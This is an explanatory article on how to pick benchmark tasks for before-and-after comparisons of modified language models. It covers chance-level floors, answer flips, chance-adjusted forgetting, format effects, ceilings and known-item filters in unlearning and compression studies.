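# How to choose evaluation tasks that measure the effect of modifying a language model

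## What is being measured when a modified model is tested?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that a developer fits to a body of text during training. Developers often change a model after training. They shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, train it further to follow instructions, or try to remove private or dangerous information from it. Researchers also switch off parts of a model to find out what those parts do. All of these are modifications, meaning deliberate changes to a trained model or to the computation it performs when it runs.

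To find out what a modification did, an experimenter gives the same questions to the unmodified and modified models, marks both sets of answers by the same rule, and compares the scores. A set of questions with its marking rule is a task, and a published task that many groups share is a benchmark. Like a medical trial that examines the same patients before and after a treatment, this comparison can only find effects in the things it measures.

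### Kinds of modification and what each experimenter wants to know

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4 instead of 16, so all the weights stay in the model but become less exact. Pruning removes weights altogether. In *UniComp*, a comparison of compression methods, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) pruned half of a model's parameters. People who compress a model hope to show that nothing was lost. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as a cheaper model that mimics the original as closely as possible, which is stricter than requiring an equally good score.

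Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, selected body of material. Post-training is the broader term for the stages that follow the initial training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) covers several of them: further training on one domain such as code, instruction tuning (which teaches a model to respond to plain requests), and training on worked reasoning, through either examples or rewards. Experimenters who modify a model in these ways expect it to improve and want to know by how much. They usually also want to know how much worse it became at other tasks.

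Editing changes one or a few facts stored in a model, for example so that it names the new holder of an office. The editor wants the model to give the new answer however someone phrases the question, and to answer all other questions as before.

Unlearning is the attempt to remove specific knowledge from a model and leave all its other capabilities in place. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure under-forgetting when the knowledge comes back in response to indirect questions, and over-forgetting when the model also loses unrelated knowledge.

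Steering changes a model's output without changing its weights. The experimenter adds a chosen set of numbers to the model's internal activations while it runs. The choice of numbers depends on the aim, which may be to change the model's tone or to make it forget something.

Ablating a component, such as a single neuron or a whole layer, means disabling it to see which abilities depend on it. An interpretability researcher may have no preferred result, but needs the ablation to harm some tasks and not others, because a component whose removal ruins every task could be doing almost anything. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, ablated neurons and removed layers at random, and used the results to predict what pruning and quantization would damage. "Ablation" also commonly means a training experiment in which a developer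 changes one ingredient and compares the resulting model with a baseline, as in the evaluation guidebook by Open Evals, a team at Hugging Face.

### Accuracy and the chance level

Most tasks mark each answer as right or wrong. Writing *s* = 1 for a right answer and *s* = 0 for a wrong one, accuracy on *N* questions is the average mark:

accuracy = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

The baseline score is the unmodified model's accuracy. It is an estimate, since the *N* questions are a sample of all the questions someone could ask about the subject. It also stands in for a capability. According to Open Evals, a score lets us claim at most that a model did well on these samples of this task, and we hope that they are a good proxy for the capability.

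The meaning of a test score depends on how the model gives its answer. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and the experimenter checks which option's letter the model assigns the highest probability. In the cloze format, the prompt leaves the options out and the experimenter compares the probabilities the model assigns to each one as a continuation. In free generation, the model writes its own answer, and a program or a second model marks it.

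Random guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. The chance level is the score expected from guessing uniformly among the options. It is 1/*k* on questions with *k* options, so 50% with two options and 25% with four, and it is close to zero when the model has to write the answer itself. An accuracy of 30% is therefore poor on a four-option test but evidence of real ability when the model writes its own answers. A before-and-after comparison depends on baseline competence, which is how far the unmodified model scores above the chance level because it can do the task. If the unmodified model is already at the chance level, it has no competence for a modification to remove.

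### Target tasks and retained tasks

A target task is one that the modification is meant to change, and a retained task is one that it is meant to leave unchanged. Unlearning benchmarks include both, as a forget set and a retain set. In the version of the TOFU benchmark that *Leak@k* (2025) uses, the model has to forget information about 20 invented authors and retain information about the other 180. For hazardous knowledge, the same paper uses the 1,273 questions of the WMDP benchmark as the target task and MMLU, a broad four-option exam in school and university subjects, as the retained task.

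Accuracy on the material to be forgotten and accuracy on the material to be retained need to be interpreted together. *MLLMEraser* (2025), which applies steering to models that take both images and text, reports that classification accuracy fell by an average of 39.6 percentage points on the material to be forgotten and stayed within 1.63% of the original on retained material. If both had fallen by 40 points, the natural conclusion would be that steering had broken the model.

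Whether a task is a target task or a retained task depends on the modification. MMLU is a retained task when someone makes a model unlearn hazardous biology, but it would be a target task for a developer who trains a model on textbooks. Compression has no target task, so every task is a retained one. The target of unlearning is a short list of facts, which the experimenter can test in many phrasings, whereas the retained material is, as Peleg and colleagues point out, every fact outside that list. No one can test all of it, so the choice of retained tasks is always a guess about what the modification might damage.

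### The four cells

Because both models answer the same questions, the experimenter can compare them question by question as well as by their totals. This is a paired comparison, and each question, or item, falls into one of four cells. Suppose that a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before a modification and 57 after it, and that the marks divide as follows:

| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong | Total |
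|---|---|---|---|
| **Unmodified model right** | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| **Unmodified model wrong** | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| **Total** | 57 | 43 | 100 |

A flip is an item that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. There are 13 flips here, of which 8 are losses (right before, wrong after, often written 1→0) and 5 are gains (wrong before, right after, or 0→1). The change in accuracy is gains minus losses, divided by the 100 items: (5 − 8)/100, or −3 points. The 52 items that both models got right and the 35 that both got wrong don't affect the change.

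A report that lists only accuracy does not show how many answers flipped between right and wrong. A drop from 60 to 57 correct answers out of 100 could come from three losses and no gains, or from 43 losses and 40 gains. In the first case, the modified model is nearly the same as the original but gets three more questions wrong. In the second, 83 of the 100 answers have flipped.

This happens in practice, though to a smaller degree. Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks and found that accuracy changed by no more than 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because two models that answer in free text rarely produce exactly the same wrong answer. Including those changes would have raised the count on MMLU by 43%.

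Damaging a model can turn some of its wrong answers into right ones. Dutta and colleagues explain these gains by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's most probable option and the next. Quantization changes the probabilities slightly, which can swap two options only where the gap is small. Models tend to have smaller margins on the questions they get wrong. When the group quantized Llama2-70b to 4 bits, 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU changed, against 13.2% of its wrong ones, and some of those changed wrong answers became right. Gains and losses therefore don't always reflect a change in what the model knows. Harmon and colleagues note that comparing two models that guess at random on two-option questions would show losses on a quarter of the items, although neither model knew any of the answers.

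Some flips do not come from the modification. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on about 25,000 questions twice, using the same command. Between the two runs, 1.31% of the marks flipped because rounding errors in the arithmetic differ from run to run. Moving the model to another type of processor flipped 2.73%. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to hold the prompt, the marking rule and the computing set-up constant, and even then some marks will flip because of rounding errors.

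The right way to read the table depends on what the experimenter wanted to know, and compression researchers disagree about it. Dutta and colleagues would count all 13 flips in the example against a compressed model, since a user who replaced the original with it would notice any changed answer. Kübler and colleagues reply that the balance between losses and gains is better evidence of degradation. They found that one 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B flipped 8.71% of items and scored 0.04 points above the original, while another flipped 9.03% and scored 0.79 points below. That works out to about 4.3% losses and 4.4% gains for the first version, and 4.9% losses and 4.1% gains for the second. The flip rates are almost the same, but only the second version got worse. Both positions seem right for their own purpose, since the total number of flips measures how different the model has become and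 the balance measures whether it has become less accurate. In the example of 100 questions, the balance is weak evidence, because 13 tosses of a fair coin would give 8 or more heads about 29% of the time.

Results from post-training need to be interpreted in a third way. Harmon and colleagues report losses and gains separately rather than as a net change, since they reason that recalling one president does not make up for forgetting another. If the same table came from an unlearning experiment on its target task, it would show a failure, because the model still knew 52 of the 60 items it had known before.

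### Why a good ranking task can miss a change in one model

Much of the advice on choosing benchmarks is about telling different models apart. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the relative variation in a single model's score across the last copies saved during training. Benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise were better at predicting, from small models, which training data would suit a larger one (a correlation of 0.79). But signal is calculated across a population of models, so it doesn't measure how much one model's score changes when someone rounds its weights.

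A test can rank models clearly and still barely register a mild modification to one of them. Suppose three models score 30, 60 and 90 on a test of 100 questions, and that 60 of the questions are far too easy for the middle model and the other 40 far too hard. A mild modification to that model would flip almost none of its answers, because few of them were close decisions. Real benchmarks contain many such questions. Kübler and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B Instruct answer the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, ten times with some randomness added, and 5,604 questions received the same mark every time. The remaining 6,428 questions accounted for 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that 4-bit quantization caused.

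Conversely, a task that is poor for ranking models can still be good at detecting damage. Benchmark users call a task saturated when all the models score near the top, which makes it useless for ranking them. Yet if heavy pruning lowers a model's score on such a task from 98% to 40%, it has clearly damaged the model. Open Evals compare saturation to setting pre-school problems for high-school students, where only failure is informative. Easy tasks are still less sensitive than harder ones, however. Under one 4-bit method, Dutta and colleagues saw 8–16% of answers flip on MMLU and only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning.

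Psychologists met the same conflict in tests on people. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that a task ranks individuals consistently only if they differ enough from one another, whereas an experimental effect is easiest to detect when everyone shows it to the same degree. For example, people are slower to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and this effect appeared in every laboratory of a large replication project. However, according to *Reliability and statistical power*, the size of the effect often does not rank people reliably from one session to the next. Health researchers similarly distinguish instruments that tell patients apart from instruments that measure change. Hankins (2008), in *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?*, notes that the standard framework requires only the second kind to be sensitive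 to change.

The two properties can also go together. *Responsiveness*, an analysis of three health scales, found rank correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 between a scale's sensitivity to change and its internal consistency, which the analysis treats as a sign of how well the scale separates patients. A benchmark that ranks models well may therefore also suit a before-and-after comparison, but the experimenter has to confirm this for the particular model and modification.

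A task is suitable for comparing a modified model with the original only if the original can do it, the expected change is large enough to detect with the number of items available, and a change in score reflects a change in the capability. The whole set of tasks must also cover the areas where the modification is likely to do damage.

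## How well must the unmodified model do the task?

Suppose a model answers 26% of the questions on a four-option science test correctly, which is about what random guessing would score. A developer who quantizes the model and gets 26% again can't conclude that quantization caused no degradation, because the score would have been almost the same if quantization had erased all the science the model knew.

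The floor argument is that a modification can take away a capability only if the model has it. A model without the capability has to guess, and on questions with *k* answer options it will score 1/*k* on average, which is the chance level. If the unmodified model already scores about 1/*k*, its score will stay there whether the modification is harmless or ruinous, so an unchanged score isn't evidence for either.

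A task on which the unmodified model already scores at the floor is dangerous because it tends to give the result the experimenter hoped for. A compressed model seems to have lost nothing. In an unlearning experiment, a retained task seems unaffected, and a target task seems to show successful forgetting even though the model had never learned the material. An interpretability researcher who ablates a component and sees no drop may conclude that the task doesn't depend on it, when the model couldn't do the task in the first place.

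Loss of knowledge alone doesn't explain a score below chance. A model that knows none of the answers on a four-option multiple-choice test can still score about 25% by guessing. If the modified model starts to write a paragraph where the marking program accepts only a letter, its accuracy can drop to zero.

### Estimating how much the model knows

To separate knowledge from luck, Harmon and colleagues assume that on each question a model either knows the answer or picks one of the *k* options at random. If it knows a share *t* of the answers, its accuracy *a* consists of those answers plus 1/*k* of the remainder:

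*a* = *t* + (1 − *t*)/*k*

Solving for *t* gives the share that the model knows, which is also the most it can forget:

*t* = (*ka* − 1)/(*k* − 1)

On 1,000 four-option questions, accuracies of 28% and 80% break down as follows:

| | Accuracy 28% | Accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | 40 | 733 |
| **Guessed right** | 240 | 67 |
| **Guessed wrong** | 720 | 200 |
| **Largest possible fall in accuracy** | 3 points | 55 points |

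The second model scores less than three times as high as the first, but it knows about 18 times as many answers. A model's accuracy can't fall by as much as the share of answers it knows, because it can still guess some of the answers it forgets. If the first model forgot all 40 answers it knows, it would guess about 10 of them right, and its accuracy would fall from 28% to 25%.

Some published comparisons include models that score near chance. In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) tested four models before and after 4-bit quantization on 500 questions from ARC-Easy, a test of school science. The last two columns below are calculated from the scores, using a chance level of 25%.

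| Model | Before | After | Room above chance | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 25.8% | 26.8% | 0.8 points | 1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 27.4% | 26.8% | 2.4 points | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 68.8% | 68.4% | 43.8 points | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.4% | 72.0% | 47.4 points | 63% |

None of the four scores changed by more than a point. This is some evidence that quantization did little harm to Llama-2 and Mistral, whose scores could have fallen by more than 40 points, but it is no evidence for OPT and Pythia. Zhuang and colleagues calculate that 500 questions are enough to reliably detect a change of about 4 points if 10% of the answers switch between right and wrong. If Pythia had lost all its knowledge of school science, its score would have fallen by only 2.4 points, from 27.4% to the 25% expected from guessing. It may have had no such knowledge already, since guessing would produce a score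 of 27.4% or better about 12% of the time. The paper presents these figures as an illustration of its method, not as tested differences.

The estimate of *t* is rough because the know-or-guess model is a simplification. A language model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, and then guesses, will score 50%. Under the formula, it would count as knowing a third of the answers, although it knows none of them. The limit on how far accuracy can fall, *a* − 1/*k*, is more reliable because it assumes only that a model without the capability scores at the chance level.

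### Chance-adjusted forgetting

Some of a model's apparent losses are questions that it first answered correctly by luck and later got wrong, and Harmon and colleagues try to remove these from the count. They tested nearly 30 pairs of models, one from before and one from after some stage of post-training, on close to 100 sets of questions. The models answered with some randomness, and the group ran every test at least three times.

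Their measure starts with *F*, the share of all items that went from right to wrong. From this they subtract the share they would expect from guessing:

*F*(chance) = (1 − *a*(before))/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*(after))

*F*(true) = *F* − *F*(chance), or zero if that is negative

The first factor in *F*(chance) is the share of questions that the model guessed right before the modification, and the second is the share it got wrong afterwards.

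Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is under 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that. Further training on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting and brought few gains in other subjects. Instruction tuning also caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly in culture and general knowledge, but brought substantial gains in mathematics. Training base models on worked reasoning caused similar forgetting and brought larger gains. Training instruction-tuned models on small sets of reasoning examples caused little forgetting or gain, and large sets had no consistent effect. They conclude that the severe forgetting described in earlier research is not universal.

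These results depend on the correction, so it is worth checking. In the paper's example, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with raw forgetting of 10%. The adjusted figure is given as about 6%, but the formula gives 8%. Lucky guesses before the modification make up 0.20/3, or 6.7%, of the questions. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 30% gives 2%, and subtracting that from the raw 10% leaves 8%. The error is in an illustration, so it may not affect the measured results.

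The 8% also differs from the share of answers that the language model forgot. Under the know-or-guess model, the known share falls from 73.3% to 60%, a net loss of 13.3 points. Lucky guesses hide some of the forgetting, because the language model still gets a quarter of the forgotten answers right, and the formula doesn't correct for this.

A more serious problem is the assumption, which Harmon and colleagues state, that guesses before and after the modification are independent. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions and has not changed. It doesn't know 26.7% of the answers. If it guesses afresh on those questions in a second run, each has a 1/4 × 3/4 chance of going from right to wrong, so 5% of all the questions will look like losses. In general, the share is (1 − *a*)/*k* for accuracy *a* and *k* options. The formula multiplies the 6.7% of questions guessed correctly in the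 first run by the 20% answered wrongly in the second, which removes only 1.3 points. The remaining 3.7 points are wrongly counted as forgetting.

The error comes from the second factor. The formula multiplies the lucky guesses by the error rate on the whole test, which is 20%. But a model has to guess again on most of the questions it guessed before, and its error rate on those is 75%.

For an unchanged model that guesses afresh, the part that the formula fails to remove is

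(1 − *a*)(*ka* − 1) / (*k*(*k* − 1))

The error is zero at the chance level, where the model guesses every answer and the formula is exact. It is largest halfway between the chance level and a perfect score. The maximum is 4.7 points on four-option questions, at an accuracy of 62.5%, and 6.3 points on two-option questions, at 75%. An error of this size can't produce moderate forgetting by itself, but it could raise a true 6% or 7% above the threshold. The finding on culture calls for particular caution because, in the paper's first version, the culture group had only two tests, and one of them, on sports, has yes-or-no answers.

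The formula can also subtract too much. A model that always gives its most probable answer will often make the same guess twice, especially after a mild modification. The quantized Llama2-70b that Dutta and colleagues tested, for example, kept most of its wrong answers. Suppose a quantized model falls from 50% to 45% on four-option questions, with real losses on 5% of the items and no gains. The formula would subtract 9.2 points, and the estimate of forgetting would be zero.

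An experimenter can check the assumption by running the unmodified model twice with the same settings and counting how many answers are right in the first run but wrong in the second. This count is based on the actual model's behaviour, but it may be too low for heavy post-training, which can change a model's guesses more than a second run does.

### When a low score is the fault of the format

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced an interpretability benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task. It explicitly requires that a model generally perform the task well before anyone analyses how it does so. The model should also perform well on the altered versions of each question that researchers use in their interventions.

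The group tested four models on several tasks. In indirect object identification, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. In the colour task, the model is given the statement that a box is brown and must answer what colour it is, with four lettered options. The group scored the models on both their written answers and a forced choice, which compares only the probabilities of the listed answers. Random guessing on the forced choice would score 50% on the name task and 25% on the other two tasks.

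| Model | Names, written | Names, forced | Colours, written | Colours, forced | ARC-Easy, written | ARC-Easy, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 100% | 92% | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| GPT-2 Small | 92% | 100% | 6% | 30% | 3% | 23% |

GPT-2 Small writes the right name 92% of the time but the right letter for a colour only 6% of the time, so it is suitable for an ablation study of the first task but not the second. Experimenters therefore have to measure unmodified performance for each combination of model and task.

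GPT-2 Small scores 6% on the four-option colour test. Writing one of the four letters at random would score 25%, so the model must often write something else. Forcing it to choose one of the four options removes that problem and raises its score to 30%. But the test has only 50 questions, and guessing would score at least 30% about a quarter of the time. So GPT-2 Small seems to have trouble with both the format and the task.

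On the names task, Llama-3.1 8B scores 71% when it writes its own answers, less than the much smaller GPT-2 Small, but 100% when it must choose between the right name and the wrong one. Its written score is low because of the marking rule, since it loses marks only when it writes something that is neither name.

Even changing the labels on the answer options can lower a model's score to about chance. When Mueller and colleagues replaced the letters A to D with random letters, the written score of Qwen-2.5 0.5B on ARC-Easy fell from 73% to 26%, although the questions tested the same science.

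Faults like these can also be mistaken for the effect of a modification. When Harmon and colleagues first gave base models the same prompts as instruction-tuned ones, models further trained on code appeared to have forgotten a lot. Many of these models had written their answers inside code, where the right answer was hard to find. The group measured much less forgetting when they added a few worked examples to the prompt to show the format.

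When the unmodified model scores low, the experimenter should read some of its raw answers before dropping the task. If a forced choice or a few examples raise the score well above chance, the model can do the task, and the experimenter should switch to that format for both the unmodified and modified models. If the score stays at chance in every reasonable format, accuracy on that task can't show whether the modification reduced the model's ability.

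### Is there a minimum score?

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) say in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that both MIB and the shared task, a competition built on MIB, focus on model-task pairs with at least 75% accuracy. They don't explain why they chose that figure. In the table above, that threshold rules out Qwen-2.5 0.5B on ARC-Easy, which falls two points short. The competition includes Llama-3.1 8B on the names task, which meets the threshold only when scored by forced choice.

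The same accuracy also reflects different amounts of knowledge in different answer formats. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, a score of 75% means that it knows 75% of the answers when it writes them itself, 67% when it chooses from four options, and 50% when it chooses from two.

The floor argument leads to a different rule, which is that the room above chance must exceed the smallest loss worth finding. This can be made exact. If a modification destroys a fraction *r* of what the model knows, accuracy falls by *r*(*a* − 1/*k*). For the test to detect the fall, it must be at least as large as the minimum detectable effect *d*, the smallest true change that a test of that size will reliably find. The baseline therefore has to satisfy

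*a* ≥ 1/*k* + *d*/*r*

With *d* at 4 points, the figure that Zhuang and colleagues give for 500 questions, the minimum baselines are:

| Share of knowledge lost | Four options | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 4% |
| Half | 33% | 8% |
| A quarter | 41% | 16% |
| A tenth | 65% | 40% |
| A twentieth | not possible | 80% |

No single threshold suits every row. A baseline of 33% is enough to tell whether heavy pruning has halved a model's knowledge. Ruling out a loss of one twentieth takes more than 500 four-option questions, however good the model is. The 75% threshold would be about right for finding a loss of 8% or more on a four-option test, but that is a coincidence of the numbers chosen here.

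The figures in the table are minimums. The baseline score is an estimate, with a margin of error of about 4 points on 500 questions, so it is safer to apply the rule to the lower end of that range. *d* may well exceed 4 points near the floor, because a model that guesses most of its answers can flip far more than 10% of them.

### The case for keeping hard tasks

One objection to this rule is that it hides the damage that matters most. The skills a model has barely acquired may be the first to fail when someone compresses it. An experimenter who keeps only the tasks the model does well would then be testing the skills least likely to fail, and would underestimate the damage. The margins that Dutta and colleagues measured give the objection some support, since they tend to be larger on the questions a model gets right.

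The objection is a good one against a high threshold such as 75%, but it is much weaker against a rule based on how far the model scores above chance. In MIB, Qwen-2.5 0.5B adds numbers of up to two digits correctly 37% of the time, so a 75% threshold would exclude this task. But the model has to write the sum itself, so the chance level is close to zero and the score can fall by 37 points. Weak skills like this belong in the comparison. The rule excludes only tasks where the score is too close to chance to fall by the amount the experimenter wants to detect.

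Something may still be lost. A model that scores 26% on a four-option test could have traces of knowledge that accuracy is too coarse to show. Accuracy records only whether the right option came first, so the usual remedy is a continuous score, which uses the probabilities themselves. Suppose that a model gives the right option a probability of 20% and a wrong one 50%. After a modification the right option has 5% and the wrong one 65%. The model is wrong both times and its accuracy does not change, but three continuous scores do:

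| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of the right answer** | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| **Loss (minus the natural logarithm of that probability)** | 1.61 | 3.00 |
| **Log ratio of the right answer to the leading wrong one** | −0.92 | −2.56 |

The last row is a logit difference, the gap between the raw scores a model computes for two answers before it turns them into probabilities. Mueller and colleagues use a measure of this kind to judge whether a method has found the right parts of a model. An experimenter can compare continuous scores item by item, just like right and wrong marks, and Kübler and colleagues extend their statistical test to non-binary scores.

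Continuous scores do not remove the floor, however, and they can change even when the model gets no better or worse at picking the right answer. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has an average loss of 1.39. If a modification makes it overconfident, so that it gives 97% to an option chosen at random and 1% to each of the others, its average loss rises to 3.46, although it is still no better than chance at picking the right answer. The average probability of the right answer is 25% in both cases, which makes it a safer measure than the loss when a model is close to chance.

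The score also has to depend on the answer. Zhuang and colleagues report both accuracy and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. On ARC-Easy, quantization raised perplexity from 39.4 to 40.3 for OPT-2.7B and from 37.0 to 38.5 for Pythia-2.8B, so it did change these two models, although their accuracy gave no useful information. But the group measured perplexity on the questions and options, leaving out the right answer. The rise suggests that the models became slightly worse at predicting the wording of science questions, but it doesn't show whether they lost any knowledge of science.

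A continuous score is worth using on a hard task if the unmodified model does better than chance by that score. This means that, on average, the model gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones, by more than the sampling error. A later fall is then a real change, but the experimenter should describe it as a weaker preference for the right answers, because a model that answered at the chance level before the modification could not do the task to begin with.

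### Ceilings

A task can also be too easy to show an improvement. A model that scores 97% on a four-option test can gain at most 3 points, which is as little as a model at 28% can lose before it reaches chance (25%). If a developer fine-tunes the 97% model and its score doesn't rise, that doesn't show that the training failed. Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B both score 100% on MIB's colour task, so no training method could raise their scores on it.

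A model with accuracy *a* can gain at most 1 − *a*. With *k* options per question, the share of answers that it doesn't know is *k*(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1), which is 4% for a score of 97% with four options. Harmon and colleagues recommend reporting the largest possible loss and gain next to the measured ones, so that readers can see whether a change was small because little could change. Their limit for gains is the share of answers that the model knows after training, which is available only after the experiment. To choose a task beforehand, an experimenter needs the share that the model doesn't know at the start.

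A low baseline leaves plenty of room for gains, but it can also exaggerate them. A base model may know an answer but fail to give it in the required form. If instruction tuning teaches it the form, its score will rise without any new knowledge. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the gain they saw in base models to this, so they then studied reasoning training in models that already followed instructions. Experimenters who expect an improvement therefore need the format checks that protect against a false floor just as much.

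The best baseline score depends on whether the modification is expected to raise or lower performance. Compression researchers look mainly for losses, so they can use tasks with high baselines, as long as the questions are not so easy that the model's answers almost never change. Developers who fine-tune a model usually need to detect both gains and losses. A baseline halfway between chance and a perfect score leaves equal room for each. That is about 62.5% for questions with four options and 50% for free-form answers. Developers can also use separate tasks, measuring hoped-for gains on those with a low but above-chance baseline and possible losses on those with a high one.

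## Should only questions the model already answers correctly be used?

Even a task on which the unmodified model scores well above chance contains questions that it can't answer. These questions are of little use in an unlearning experiment, and the model's guesses on them add noise. Some experimenters therefore apply a known-item filter, which keeps only the questions that the unmodified model reliably answers correctly. This can make a comparison much clearer, but a careless filter produces drops in accuracy that the modification didn't cause.

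### Right in all 24 orders

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used the strictest published filter of this kind in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits a model's internal activations into thousands of features, some of which match recognisable topics. They wanted to know whether changing a few biology features would make a model forget hazardous biology.

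Their target task was the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP. Gemma-2b-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, answered 560 of them correctly, or 44.0%. Because guessing would give about 25%, they asked the model every question 24 times, once for each order of the four options, and kept only the questions it got right every time. That left 172 questions, or 13.5%. They filtered the retained task in the same way, which left 97 MMLU questions on history, geography, computer science and ageing.

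The paper also gives a count for gemma-2-2b-it, a newer model of similar size, but it is misprinted as 1,522 out of 1,273, followed by the other model's percentage. A later survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, gives 522, or 41.0% of the questions, without explaining the correction. That number is plausible because it is about three times the 172 kept for gemma-2b-it, and about three times as many MMLU questions were also kept for the newer model (300 against 97).

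The filter lets the score fall much further. If gemma-2b-it lost all its biology knowledge and answered at random, its accuracy would drop by 19 points on the full set, from 44% to 25%, and by 75 points on the 172 filtered questions, from 100% to 25%.

On the filtered questions, Farrell and colleagues found that setting a biology feature to zero had no noticeable effect, so they had to set it to a negative value. Doing this to 10 or 20 features removed a significant part of gemma-2-2b-it's knowledge. Compared with an existing fine-tuning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), it reduced performance more on the retained MMLU questions but less on predicting ordinary web text.

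Testing all 24 orders again after the modification is also useful. In one case study, changing a single feature made gemma-2b-it answer a question wrongly in 19 of the 24 orders. Across other features and questions, the number ranged from 2 to 24. Where only two orders produced a wrong answer, an experimenter who tested just one of those two could conclude that the model had lost a fact that it still gave in the other 22.

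Modified models can also develop a preference for one letter. After RMU, gemma-2b-it answered "A" on 62% of the questions, compared with 25% before. A model that always answers "A" is right in 6 of the 24 possible orders of the answer choices, so Farrell and colleagues count a question as completely forgotten if the model gets it right in six or fewer.

### Why one baseline run is a poor filter

A cheaper filter would keep every question that the unmodified model gets right once. Suppose that a model knows the answers to 400 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will guess 150 of the other 600 correctly and score 55%. The experimenter keeps those 550 questions and puts them to the same model again. If it guesses afresh, the results are as follows:

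| | All questions | Right in the first run | Right again in the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known** | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| **Guessed** | 600 | 150 | 37.5 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 550 | 437.5 |

The model now scores 437.5 out of 550, or 79.5%. Its score on the selected questions has fallen by about 20 points, although nobody has modified the model. Its accuracy on the full test would still be 55%, because it would guess about 112 of the 450 discarded questions correctly the second time. The filter removed every question on which the model could improve, so the score could fall but not rise.

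Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If a doctor retests only the patients with the highest blood pressure readings, their average will drop even without treatment, because some of the first readings were high by chance.

With baseline accuracy *a* and *k* options, an unchanged model that guesses afresh loses (1 − *a*)/*k* of all the questions, as in the previous section. Dividing this by *a*, the share that the filter kept, gives the fall on the selected items:

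fall = (1 − *a*)/(*ka*)

If an unchanged model guesses again on four-option questions it doesn't know, its accuracy on the questions it got right the first time will fall by about 6 points if it originally scored 80%, and by about 32 points if it scored 44%, as gemma-2b-it did. If Farrell and colleagues had kept all 560 questions that gemma-2b-it first got right, the model would have appeared to forget almost a third of them without being modified.

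Running the same prompts twice often won't reveal which correct answers were lucky guesses, because many models repeat their guesses. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an unmodified model gave different answers on two computing devices to only 20 of 2,358 questions, or 0.8%. An experimenter might mistake such close agreement for evidence of knowledge, even where the model has only repeated a lucky guess.

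Correct guesses may not survive the modification, because their margins over the other options are likely to be small. The resulting drop in accuracy first appears in the modified model, where it looks exactly like forgetting. Detecting these guesses beforehand requires a second run of the original model that changes something that shouldn't matter if the model knows the answer, such as the order of the options or the wording of the question.

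### Separating knowledge from luck

One remedy is to require several correct answers. If each test produces a fresh guess, the number of lucky items falls by a factor of four each time. For the model in the example:

| Correct answers required | Lucky items kept | All items kept | Fall on a further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 150 | 550 | 20.5 points |
| **2** | 38 | 438 | 6.4 points |
| **3** | 9 | 409 | 1.7 points |
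| **4** | 2 | 402 | 0.4 points |

Four tests would be enough if all wrong answers came from random guessing. The right answer should appear once in each of the four positions, so that a model that always picks the same letter can't pass. Screening out partial knowledge takes more tests. A model that can rule out two options and guesses between the other two has a 6% chance of passing four tests, but almost no chance of passing 24.

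Requiring correct answers in all 24 orders also excludes many questions the model knows. If a model gets a question right in 90% of orders, and its errors are independent, it will pass all 24 only 8% of the time. With a threshold of 20 correct answers out of 24, it would pass 91% of the time. For gemma-2b-it, the know-or-guess formula gives about 322 known questions, nearly twice the 172 that passed. Partial knowledge inflates that estimate, but the gap still suggests that the filter is very strict.

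A second remedy is to select the questions on one run and take the baseline score from another. In the example, the experimenter would use the first run only to choose the 550 questions, then give them in a new order to both the unmodified and modified models. If the modified model scores 75%, it has lost 4.5 points from the unmodified model's score of 79.5% on the same re-test. The loss would seem to be 25 points if it were measured from the 100% that the selection guarantees. This remedy takes only one extra run, and it corrects the comparison even if the set still includes some questions that the model first answered correctly by luck.

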